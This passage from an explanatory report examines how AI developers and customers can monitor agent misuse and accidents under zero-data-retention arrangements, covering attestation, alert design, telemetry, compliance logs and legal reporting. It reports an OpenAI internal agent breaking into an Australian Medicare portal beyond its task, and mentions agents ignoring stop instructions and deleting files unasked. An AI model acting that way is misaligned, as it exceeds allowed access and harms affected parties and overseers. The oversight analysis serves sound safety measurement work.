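Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September 2026. It lets the bank store the monitoring data in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under its own keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's API documentation uses the term "Sealed Safety Data" for this material. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the bank's traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. They send any flags directly to the bank, whose staff decide what to do.

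| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | On the customer's infrastructure with ZDR; in OpenAI's storage under the other version | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses that option |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses that option |
| What the software reads | The content of related interactions | A rolling window of traffic |
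| What the customer receives | The full alert | Flags, which its own staff review |
| What the developer's staff receive | The alert's category and severity, without content | No content for review, if the customer chooses fully automated review |

The conditions in Anthropic's column matter because customers opt in to storage, keys and fully automated review separately. An analyst who knows only that a firm uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can't tell where its data is or whether Anthropic's reviewers can open it. Anthropic charges nothing for the service, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing, reading and transferring the data. An agent that reads large files all day could produce a noticeable bill, which gives the customer a reason to keep less. According to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*, customers store the data under their own retention policies.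 Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the length of the rolling window, so it is hard to know how slowly a pattern could develop and still be detected.

If each customer's content is stored in a separate account, the software must pass some information between accounts to recognize, for example, that one attacker is using keys stolen from two banks. Both companies mention patterns across accounts, but neither explains in its announcement how its system would compare accounts belonging to different customers.

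It is also unclear how Anthropic's two-year exception for flagged sessions applies to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's documentation applies the exception "regardless of arrangement" and lists Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a form of ZDR, but Anthropic's announcement says flags go to the customer and its own staff don't need to review them. The exception may apply only to flags from the classifiers that check requests in real time. A bank that cares about the difference would want its contract to settle the question.

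### How far the systems had got by December 2026

OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. A Russian news report from 28 November, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), says the rollout began in September as planned. OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to an appendix of the white paper and to a setup guide, and requires those who combine ZDR with Private Safety Processing to set up storage they control. The system has therefore moved beyond a preview, though the documentation doesn't state how many customers use it. The system does not change consumer plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

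Anthropic had opened a beta version of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to enterprise customers by late November, according to the same Russian report. In December, Anthropic's documentation listed the system alongside HIPAA-ready access and the older form of ZDR, now called Legacy ZDR. Its list of compatible features applies only to Anthropic's own API, although Anthropic had promised equivalent controls on the other companies' clouds. Anthropic's application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, warns that applying doesn't guarantee access.

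Customers under the new ZDR arrangement also can't submit new batches of requests through Anthropic's API or run sessions in Claude Managed Agents. A bank that wants to run an agent must either let Anthropic host it under ordinary retention or host the agent itself. Other features, such as hosted code execution, can still leave data with Anthropic, as they can under Legacy ZDR.

While they wait, eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ZDR. Anthropic limits this option to a customer's internal business applications, so it would cover the bank's coding agent but probably not a chatbot for account holders. Some companies that build products on Claude may extend the option to their business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. The usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can change or withdraw the option, including in response to misuse.

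The interim option is in tension with Anthropic's argument for the 30-day rule. If detecting the most sophisticated misuse requires stored data, Anthropic can't detect it among these customers until they move to the new system. Anthropic seems to have accepted that risk for selected firms for a limited time.

It also makes trends hard to interpret. A bank that used Fable 5 with retention in July could have switched to ZDR in September and to customer-held storage in December. Of those three months, Anthropic would have the bank's content only for July. If the accident rate in Anthropic's stored data fell between July and October, that might be because banks with agents on live systems had left the dataset.

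### How software can read what staff can't

Encrypting the content with the bank's key doesn't by itself keep it from the developer. A classifier can't read encrypted text, so the monitoring software must hold the decrypted text in a computer's memory. Anyone who fully controls that computer could normally copy the text. A company can forbid its staff to copy it and log their access, or it can use hardware designed to prevent copying.

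Engineers call the second approach confidential computing. It uses a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor that keeps a program's memory encrypted and separate from everything else on the machine, including the administrator's tools. The bank also needs evidence of which program is running inside, which *attestation* provides.

1. The developer gives the bank the *hash* of an approved monitoring program. A hash is a short code calculated from the program, and it changes if anyone alters the program.
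2. The program starts inside the protected environment. The chip calculates the hash of what it has loaded and signs the result with a key built into the hardware.
3. The bank's key service checks the signature and compares the two hashes.
4. If they match, the service releases the decryption key to that program and nothing else.
5. The program reads the text and outputs an alert if it finds a pattern.

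If someone at the developer changed the program to save every prompt to a file, the hash would change and the bank's service would withhold the key.

Published designs show that this is feasible for language models. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes a system built on confidential-computing hardware from AMD and NVIDIA, including how the user's app verifies the attestation. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype for Intel processors and NVIDIA's H100 chips that attests both the main processor and the graphics chip. Attesting the graphics chip matters because language models mostly run on graphics chips, and text sent to an unverified one would lose its protection. The prototype also keeps a tamper-proof log of software versions that outsiders can check.

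Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless. An approved program could still leak content through its alerts. If an alert can contain only one of 20 categories and one of five severity levels, it has 100 possible values and carries less than seven bits, about as much as one typed character. An alert with a free-text summary could repeat a merger plan. OpenAI's choice to receive only a category and severity therefore helps protect content, provided that the software can't send anything else.

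The customer also has to trust the makers of the hardware, the operators of outside networks and the abuse-monitoring systems themselves, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on these systems. Software updates cause a practical problem too, because every improvement to a classifier changes its hash. If the bank takes two weeks to approve each new version, its agents run under an outdated classifier in the meantime. If it lets the developer approve updates automatically, the check protects it much less.

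OpenAI is building infrastructure that could support safety checks without routine human access. The description of Tetali's talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* presents confidential computing and attestation as ways to do this. Tetali, who leads the team building the infrastructure, lists updates, appeals, incidents and the boundaries of trust as unsolved problems. On 25 November 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that a small group of customers was testing Private Inference. This product processes prompts and responses inside attested environments so that OpenAI can't read them, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reported that OpenAI had not yet disclosed the technical details, the customers or a launch date.

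Private Inference protects data while the model is running, and Private Safety Processing, which belongs to the same range of products, protects content stored for later comparison. OpenAI's August preview and Anthropic's September announcement describe customer-controlled storage and keys, but neither mentions confidential computing, so the monitoring systems may not have the protection OpenAI is testing for inference.

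If Private Inference spreads, it could further reduce what OpenAI observes. With ordinary ZDR, the text passes through servers where OpenAI can run any classifier. Inside an attested environment, OpenAI could run only programs that pass the customer's check, so a new study of agent accidents would need to be part of an approved program.

### False alarms and appeals

In the invented example, the eighth suspicious request raised the probability of an attack to 40%. That calculation left out people with a good reason to send the same requests, such as authorised security testers. If there are ten testers for every attacker and their requests look identical, the probability of an attack can't rise above 1 in 11, or about 9%, however many requests the software compares, so the account never reaches the 10% threshold. The developer could lower the threshold and accept ten false alarms for each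 attack, or it could ask somebody who knows whether the test was authorised.

Apart from privacy, a good reason to send alerts to the customer is that a customer such as a bank knows whether the agent's activity was authorized. This also applies to agent accidents, since the bank's engineer can say immediately whether she wanted a folder deleted.

An appeal is harder because OpenAI knows only the category and severity of an alert when it acts on it. The bank can contest the decision by sharing the relevant content, but the duties that led it to choose ZDR may forbid that. A law firm, for example, could be unable to show that a flagged session was innocent without disclosing a client's documents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted at the time of the preview that OpenAI had given few details about false positives.

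Anthropic has published one relevant figure. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's newest cybersecurity safeguards wrongly block harmless content 60% less often than before. A bank can't use this figure to estimate how many flags to expect from Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, because Anthropic doesn't give the starting number and the figure describes safeguards that block content.

### Customers who don't follow up

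Customer-held storage moves much of the investigation to the customer. Gogia says that ZDR shifts this burden rather than removing it, and that Private Safety Processing was never meant to be a forensic record. A large bank has a security team to investigate an alert, but at a software company with 12 employees, the same alert may go unread.

This affects any statistics the system produces. Suppose two customers each receive 50 alerts, of which ten are real. The first investigates all 50 and confirms ten. The second has time for only ten, chosen at random, and confirms two. If the developer counts confirmed cases, the second customer looks five times as safe. If it counts alerts, the customers correctly look the same, but each appears to have had 50 incidents instead of ten.

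The developer could correct for this if customers reported how many alerts they had investigated as well as how many they had confirmed. Two confirmed out of ten investigated would imply about ten among all 50 alerts, but only if the second customer chose its ten at random. In practice a busy team investigates the alerts that look worst, so the estimate would be too high. Neither company asks customers for these numbers in its announcement.

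Uneven follow-up would bias the evidence against the claim being tested. Most confirmed cases would come from firms with strong security teams, few from small businesses, and none from consumers, who aren't part of these arrangements.

### Who checks the monitoring

Customers can check part of the system themselves. If the data sits in a customer's own cloud account, the account's logs record each time Anthropic's or OpenAI's software reads a file. The customer can also test the monitoring by planting harmless sessions that imitate a pattern the system should detect. If it plants 50 and receives alerts for 40, the system's sensitivity to that pattern is about 80%. The customer would need the developer's agreement first, because a convincing test could get its account suspended. Few firms have both the skill and the time to run such tests.

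A customer can't see how well the system works for others, so outside assessors would have to cover several customers. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to work inside the company. Their first assessments concern models during training and internal use, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. These assessments may improve the monitoring methods that OpenAI later applies to customers, but they won't show whether Private Safety Processing detects what it should or keeps content from staff. Gogia thinks the architecture is entirely feasible and that verification is the hard part.

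### Whether the developer can now calculate a rate

Requiring retention restores the most useful evidence. With 30 days of prompts, outputs and tool calls, Anthropic could in principle run a new classifier over past sessions, as it does with other customers' data, but it might not have permission to do so. Anthropic says it keeps Covered Model data to support its safety work, and the examples it gives are all types of misuse, such as espionage and extortion. Whether a study of accidental deletions counts as safety work may depend on each customer's contract.

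In the invented traffic used earlier, the developer ordinarily stores 75% of an agent's activity, ZDR customers account for 10%, and customers of other companies' clouds account for 15%. If every ZDR customer accepted retention, coverage would rise to 85%. If half of the ZDR activity moved to older models to avoid retention, coverage would rise to 80%. Suppose the same percentages apply to sessions, the observed rate stays at 2 unsafe actions per 10,000, and the limit is 5. At 75% coverage, the agent would exceed the limit only if the missing sessions were more than 7 times as risky as the observed ones. That threshold rises to 8.5 times at 80% coverage and 11 times at 85%. The added coverage makes the conclusion safer, but a developer that already had 75% gains less than one might expect from a rule that many customers disliked.

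Customer-held storage leaves the developer's own collection of content at 75%. What it adds depends on the system.

| Arrangement | What the developer gains for ZDR customers | Use for a rate of accidental deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Content, where Anthropic handles the data | Good, if the contract permits the study |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | Encrypted content that only software reads | Possible, if OpenAI may run such a classifier |
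| OpenAI's Safety Retention | Flagged content from selected customers | None |
| Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Categories and severities of alerts | None, unless accidents have a category |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Flags go to the customer, and Anthropic mentions no totals for itself | None, unless customers report the results |

OpenAI's alerts come closest to a count. OpenAI could divide the number of alerts in each category by the number of requests, which it knows from billing. But that rate would include false alerts, and OpenAI doesn't say how many real cases the system misses. Its preview describes the alerts as signals of potential misuse, but also mentions agents that ignore an instruction to stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats misuse and misalignment together when it discusses deployment. OpenAI may therefore intend to detect some unsafe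 actions by agents as well. Neither company's announcement suggests that the software detects mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder because it misread a path.

The monitoring software already reads whole sessions in the customer's storage, so a second classifier would not be hard to add. It could look for deletions the user hadn't asked for and report monthly totals of the sessions it checked and the sessions it flagged. The bank's staff could check the flagged sessions without showing them to anyone else. Anthropic or OpenAI would learn the bank's rate without reading any of its text. The bank would still have to agree, and it would want an assurance that the developer wouldn't publish the rate under the bank's name.

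## Gather evidence that does not depend on the developer's logs

A bank that runs an agent on its own machines can keep its own record of what the agent does, whatever its contract lets the developer store. It doesn't have to wait for the developer to add accident detection to its monitoring software. Evidence can also come from reports that the law requires, people who agree to be studied, developers' internal tests and accidents that become public.

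### Export events to the employer

Claude Code can export OpenTelemetry events to a server the employer chooses, though Anthropic says the export is off unless someone configures it. It works in non-interactive runs, under zero data retention, and when the model is accessed through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Employers can therefore record much of the activity that AI developers' usage studies tend to miss.

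For the bank engineer's deletion, the default settings would record that the shell tool ran successfully and how long it took, but not the command or her request. The bank would have to set `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` to record the command and `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS=1` to record the request.

Recent versions also record the permission mode for each tool call, so the bank could count the calls that ran with approval prompts bypassed. That count is close to the denominator missing from OpenAI's statement about deleted files. From version 2.1.310, events from a subagent identify both the subagent and the agent that started it. An analyst could then connect the main agent's copying of `ledger-2019` with the subagent's deletion of `/tmp`.

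In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether a call may run, and an event records the verdict and sometimes the rule behind it, such as `data_exfiltration`. Counting blocked calls avoids reading commands, but it measures only the attempts that Claude Code stopped and misses every accident that got through. Anthropic also warns that a classifier check that fails partway can appear as a block, so a technical fault could look like a burst of unsafe behaviour.

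Event definitions also change. Some versions of Claude Code sent a separate `safety_event`, which could identify a dangerous removal, but versions from 2.1.312 onward don't send it. A bank that counted those events would have seen its count fall to zero after updating to one of these later versions.

Like the agent's transcript, the export doesn't record what happens inside the programs that the agent starts, so a script that deletes 5,000 files would appear as one event. The export misses sessions on personal laptops unless the owners set it up, and staff can switch off parts of it unless administrators lock those settings. The privacy risk is mainly to employees. Events from a session signed in to a Claude account include the user's email address, and detailed logging can copy passwords or client data into the employer's security system.

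### Retrieve transcripts through the Compliance API

The Compliance API gives an employer fuller text with less work. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that Anthropic records local sessions as their requests reach its servers, without installing anything on the laptop. The employer can retrieve the prompts, replies, tool calls and text results. The employer doesn't need Anthropic to agree to run a study, but the evidence still comes from Anthropic's logs.

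The API covers staff signed in to Claude Enterprise accounts, once their organisation has enabled it. It doesn't return Claude Code sessions that use an API key from Anthropic's developer console or another company's cloud, or local sessions under zero data retention (ZDR). A bank with ZDR needs the OpenTelemetry export instead.

The six-year default can also be misleading, because any retention period an organisation sets for chats replaces it. An administrator who chose the 30-day minimum to protect ordinary chats would also shorten the record of agent accidents, and lengthening the period later wouldn't restore expired records.

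The transcripts leave out the model's thinking, its standing instructions and images. By default, the API cuts each tool input to 10,000 bytes, so the end of a long script may be missing unless the analyst asks for more. One job can count as two sessions because clearing the conversation starts a new session record. None of the text is masked, so a transcript can contain working passwords.

An employer can run the Compliance API and OpenTelemetry together, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, which announced the coverage as a beta for Enterprise customers. The employer could count events with OpenTelemetry and open transcripts only for suspicious cases. OpenAI also has a compliance platform for enterprise customers and released a new system for conversation logs in March 2026.

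### Count unsafe actions and share only the total

Suppose the bank wants to know how often Claude Code deletes files that a user wanted to keep. With detailed logging on, the bank could do the following (all figures are invented).

1. It counts the sessions in a month in which somebody or something submitted a prompt, and finds 40,000. Claude Code's own session counter would be too high, because it also includes sessions that never received a prompt.
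2. It searches the successful commands for ones that delete files, which leaves 6,000 sessions.
3. A program running on the bank's servers compares each deletion with the user's request and flags 150 sessions.
4. Security staff read those 150, ask the users where necessary, and confirm nine accidents.
5. They also read 600 of the other 5,850 sessions with deletions, chosen at random, and find no accidents.

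The confirmed rate is 9 in 40,000, or 2.25 per 10,000. By the rule of three, the random check puts the accident rate among the unflagged sessions below about 0.5%, so there could be up to about 29 missed accidents. The true rate could therefore be as high as 9.5 per 10,000, not counting deletions by scripts whose commands didn't look like deletions in step 2.

The bank can send the developer the number of sessions, the confirmed accidents, the results of the random check and its definition of an accident. It doesn't need to send any prompts, commands or names.

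If even the count of nine is sensitive, several banks can reveal only their combined total. Suppose banks A, B and C had nine, four and two accidents. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one bank adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own.

| Bank | True count | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | + 700 + 90 | 799 |
| B | 4 | − 700 + 250 | −446 |
| C | 2 | − 90 − 250 | −338 |
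| Total | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The masks cancel, so the developer learns that there were 15 accidents but not how many each bank had. This is a simple form of *secure aggregation*. It keeps bank A's count private as long as B and C don't both give their masks to the developer.

A few such totals could make a developer's rate much more informative. In the earlier invented example, the developer saw 60% of sessions, found 2 unsafe actions per 10,000 in them, and had set an overall limit of 5 per 10,000. The missing 40% could have a rate of up to 9.5 without the overall rate exceeding the limit. If firms with half of the missing sessions reported a rate of 2.25, the remaining 20% of all sessions could have a rate of up to 16.75.

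The firms should agree to report their counts before they start counting. If they decide afterwards, those with good results will be more willing to share, and the totals will make the agent look safer than it is.

### Legal duties to keep logs and report incidents

The European Union's AI Act requires AI systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically. The provider (usually the company that developed the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) must each keep these logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the bank ran a high-risk agent under ZDR, the developer would have no content logs to keep, and the duty would apply to any logs the bank held itself.

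Most coding agents are probably outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, hiring and safety systems for critical infrastructure, but not general software development. Coverage depends on the use, so an agent that decides who gets a loan would lose its high-risk status if it only wrote code for the bank's website. The high-risk duties also aren't in force yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

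Once the duties apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform in use, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. The data can come from deployers, so a provider could ask a bank for totals like the ones above. Providers will also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and sooner in the worst cases. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so the loss of one engineer's home directory would be very unlikely to qualify.

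Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, already have a separate duty to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. This duty applies whether or not the agent built on the model is high-risk.

Two American state laws also set a high threshold for reporting, so neither would produce a count of ordinary accidents. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, normally within 15 days of discovery. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

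The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to report major technology incidents to financial regulators, whether or not an AI agent caused them. Regulators could learn from these reports about some of the costliest agent accidents at firms that don't discuss them publicly, but a developer has no general right to see the reports.

A duty to report can also discourage monitoring, because a company required to report only the problems it discovers may choose not to search for them. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) makes this point about laws against the misuse of AI, and draws a comparison with the American law on child sexual abuse material, which requires online services to report what they find but not to monitor for it. The same incentive applies to accidents, since a developer that never runs a classifier to detect deleted files will have few deletions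 to report.

As an alternative, he considers mandatory record-keeping, modelled on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which required American banks to keep records of customers and transactions. People tell AI systems far more intimate things than their bank records show, so he suggests limits such as scanning only for defined dangers and deleting data after a set period. Scanning only for catastrophic misuse would miss the bank's accident, so a law meant to measure accidents would need to define the dangers differently.

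### Ask volunteers, or pay them

A hobbyist has no employer to collect events and usually no duty to report anything, but researchers can ask hobbyists for transcripts. With Claude Code's default settings, a volunteer could donate a month of past work from her own machine. Researchers should ask for every session from that month so that volunteers don't leave out embarrassing ones.

A paid study can record more than a transcript does. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 programmers to do 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. It paid them $150 an hour, randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and had them record their screens. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

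METR was measuring speed, but the same design could be used to study accidents. A recording shows what the user did outside the agent, and researchers can ask her whether she wanted a file deleted. The volunteers misjudged their own speed, which is a reason to examine the recordings as well as ask people how often their agents go wrong.

The sample would have to be much larger. Even if all 246 tasks had used an agent without an accident, the upper bound on the accident rate would be about 1.2% by the rule of three. To show that accidents happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, researchers would need about 30,000 accident-free tasks. METR's tasks took about two hours each, so pay alone would come to around $9 million.

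People who take part may also differ from those who don't. METR's participants worked on open-source projects, so they could show strangers their screens. In METR's follow-up, some programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. A safety study wouldn't need to forbid AI, but participants might still hold back work on live systems. Researchers can reduce this problem by inviting users at random, asking for consent before the work starts, and comparing those who refuse with those who accept on facts such as account type and permission mode.

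Each participant gives up a lot of privacy, since a screen recording can capture private messages and other people's data. But the participants know what they are giving up, and a study of a few hundred people exposes far fewer users than keeping everyone's sessions.

### The Medicare portal and developers' own agents

A developer can keep full records of its own staff's sessions and internal tests because no customer contract prevents it. The case of an agent that accessed an Australian government website in June 2026 is a useful test of how much those records help.

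Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages released in Australia's parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

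| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

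According to *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, the agent was running in an internal evaluation, so this wasn't an employee's everyday use. OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It must have kept some record of those runs, detailed enough to list what the agent had read and written. The published accounts don't specify whether it had complete transcripts.

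Nothing in those accounts suggests that missing records caused the delay. OpenAI had the evidence but apparently had no check that detected the break-in when it happened. Keeping the records still made it possible to detect the break-in later. If OpenAI had deleted them after 30 days and the review had reached this run only in August, the review might have found nothing.

OpenAI already knew about the incident during the 29 days between the internal document and the email, so better logs or longer retention wouldn't have shortened that part of the delay. It then sent its warning to an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

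The government's own systems were an independent source of evidence, but they also failed to detect the break-in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why. Anyone who relies on the affected party to notice an agent's unsafe action should allow for the possibility that it won't.

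OpenAI identified activity on several Australian government sites. Dünya reports that later checks of three others found only normal access to public information. A site's owner can often determine whether access was authorised, which the agent's transcript alone may not show.

The incident can't be used to estimate how often deployed agents commit break-ins. OpenAI hasn't said how many of the billions of runs could have produced one, and the agent had fewer safeguards than a customer's would. Records of developers' staff using agents at work would be closer to ordinary use, but OpenAI's employees run far more agents in parallel than its customers do. Internal records are better for finding faults, which the developer can then look for among customers, than for estimating how often those faults occur.

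### Public traces and reported accidents

Agents also leave public traces. Some coding agents name themselves as co-authors of their commits (saved changes to code), so researchers can find those commits on sites such as GitHub and check whether somebody later reversed them. A reversal does not necessarily mean the code was bad, because a programmer may undo good code after a change of plan. Public repositories also exclude private projects and would not show the deletion of the engineer's home directory, which was never in a repository.

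Programmers also publish packages that give agents new tools, such as tools for sending email or changing a database. Researchers can count these packages and their downloads to see which powers people are giving to agents. A download doesn't show that an agent used the tool, and automated systems may download the same package many times. The bank's internal tools wouldn't appear in these counts. Using these sources intrudes little on privacy because the material is already public, though commits can still identify the people who made them.

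Accident reports are closer to the events of interest, but people report only some accidents. Suppose hobbyists and banks each have 1,000 accidents in a year. If 2% of the hobbyists' accidents and 0.1% of the banks' become public, a database of public accidents will contain 20 from hobbyists and one from a bank. A reader might conclude that hobbyists have 20 times as many accidents, when the two groups differ only in how often their accidents become public. Even if people reported every accident, the database would lack the denominator needed to calculate an accident rate, such as the number of tasks the agents performed.

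Growth in reports is just as hard to interpret. If reports double in a month, the agent may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or a famous case may have prompted others to report incidents. De Mello Barreto calls documented incidents "the tip of the iceberg" and points out that reports of successful attacks also leave out the attempts that somebody stopped.

A verified report establishes that a fault exists, as with the `$HOME` deletions, and a developer can try to reproduce it. Verified reports also give a minimum number of accidents. If ten unrelated users prove that the same version deleted their files, there were at least ten, whatever the developer's data show.

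### What each source can add

| Source | What it records | Whom it covers | What it misses | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry export | Tool calls and permissions, plus commands and prompts if the employer turns them on | Organisations that set it up, including those with ZDR | What scripts do internally; staff's personal machines | Employer can monitor staff; may copy secrets |
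| Compliance API | Text of local sessions | Claude Enterprise accounts without ZDR | Other companies' clouds; the state of the disk | Unmasked text, kept for six years by default |
| Legally required reports | Serious incidents that a company discovers | Companies and systems within each law | Ordinary accidents; incidents nobody looks for | Low for a report, higher for the logs behind it |
| Donated transcripts | Whole sessions | People who agree | Confidential work | High for each donor |
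| Paid field studies | Sessions, screens and the user's intentions | Recruited participants | Rare accidents, unless the study is very large | Very high for each participant |
| Developers' internal records | Potentially everything the agent did | Staff, evaluations and training runs | Customers' systems and habits | Low for customers; staff lose some privacy |
| Public code and tool packages | Published changes and available tools | People who work in the open | Private work and local damage | Low |
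| Accident reports | Individual failures | People who notice and report | Successful sessions and most unreported accidents | Depends on the details published |

The OpenTelemetry export is the most promising of these sources for estimating the rate of accidents at businesses, because it can supply both the number of accidents and the number of sessions. Employers would still have to agree to count them and share the totals. Hobbyists have no equivalent source. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home will usually appear only in donated transcripts, a field study or an accident report. If many businesses began sharing totals, hobbyists could become the group researchers know least about.
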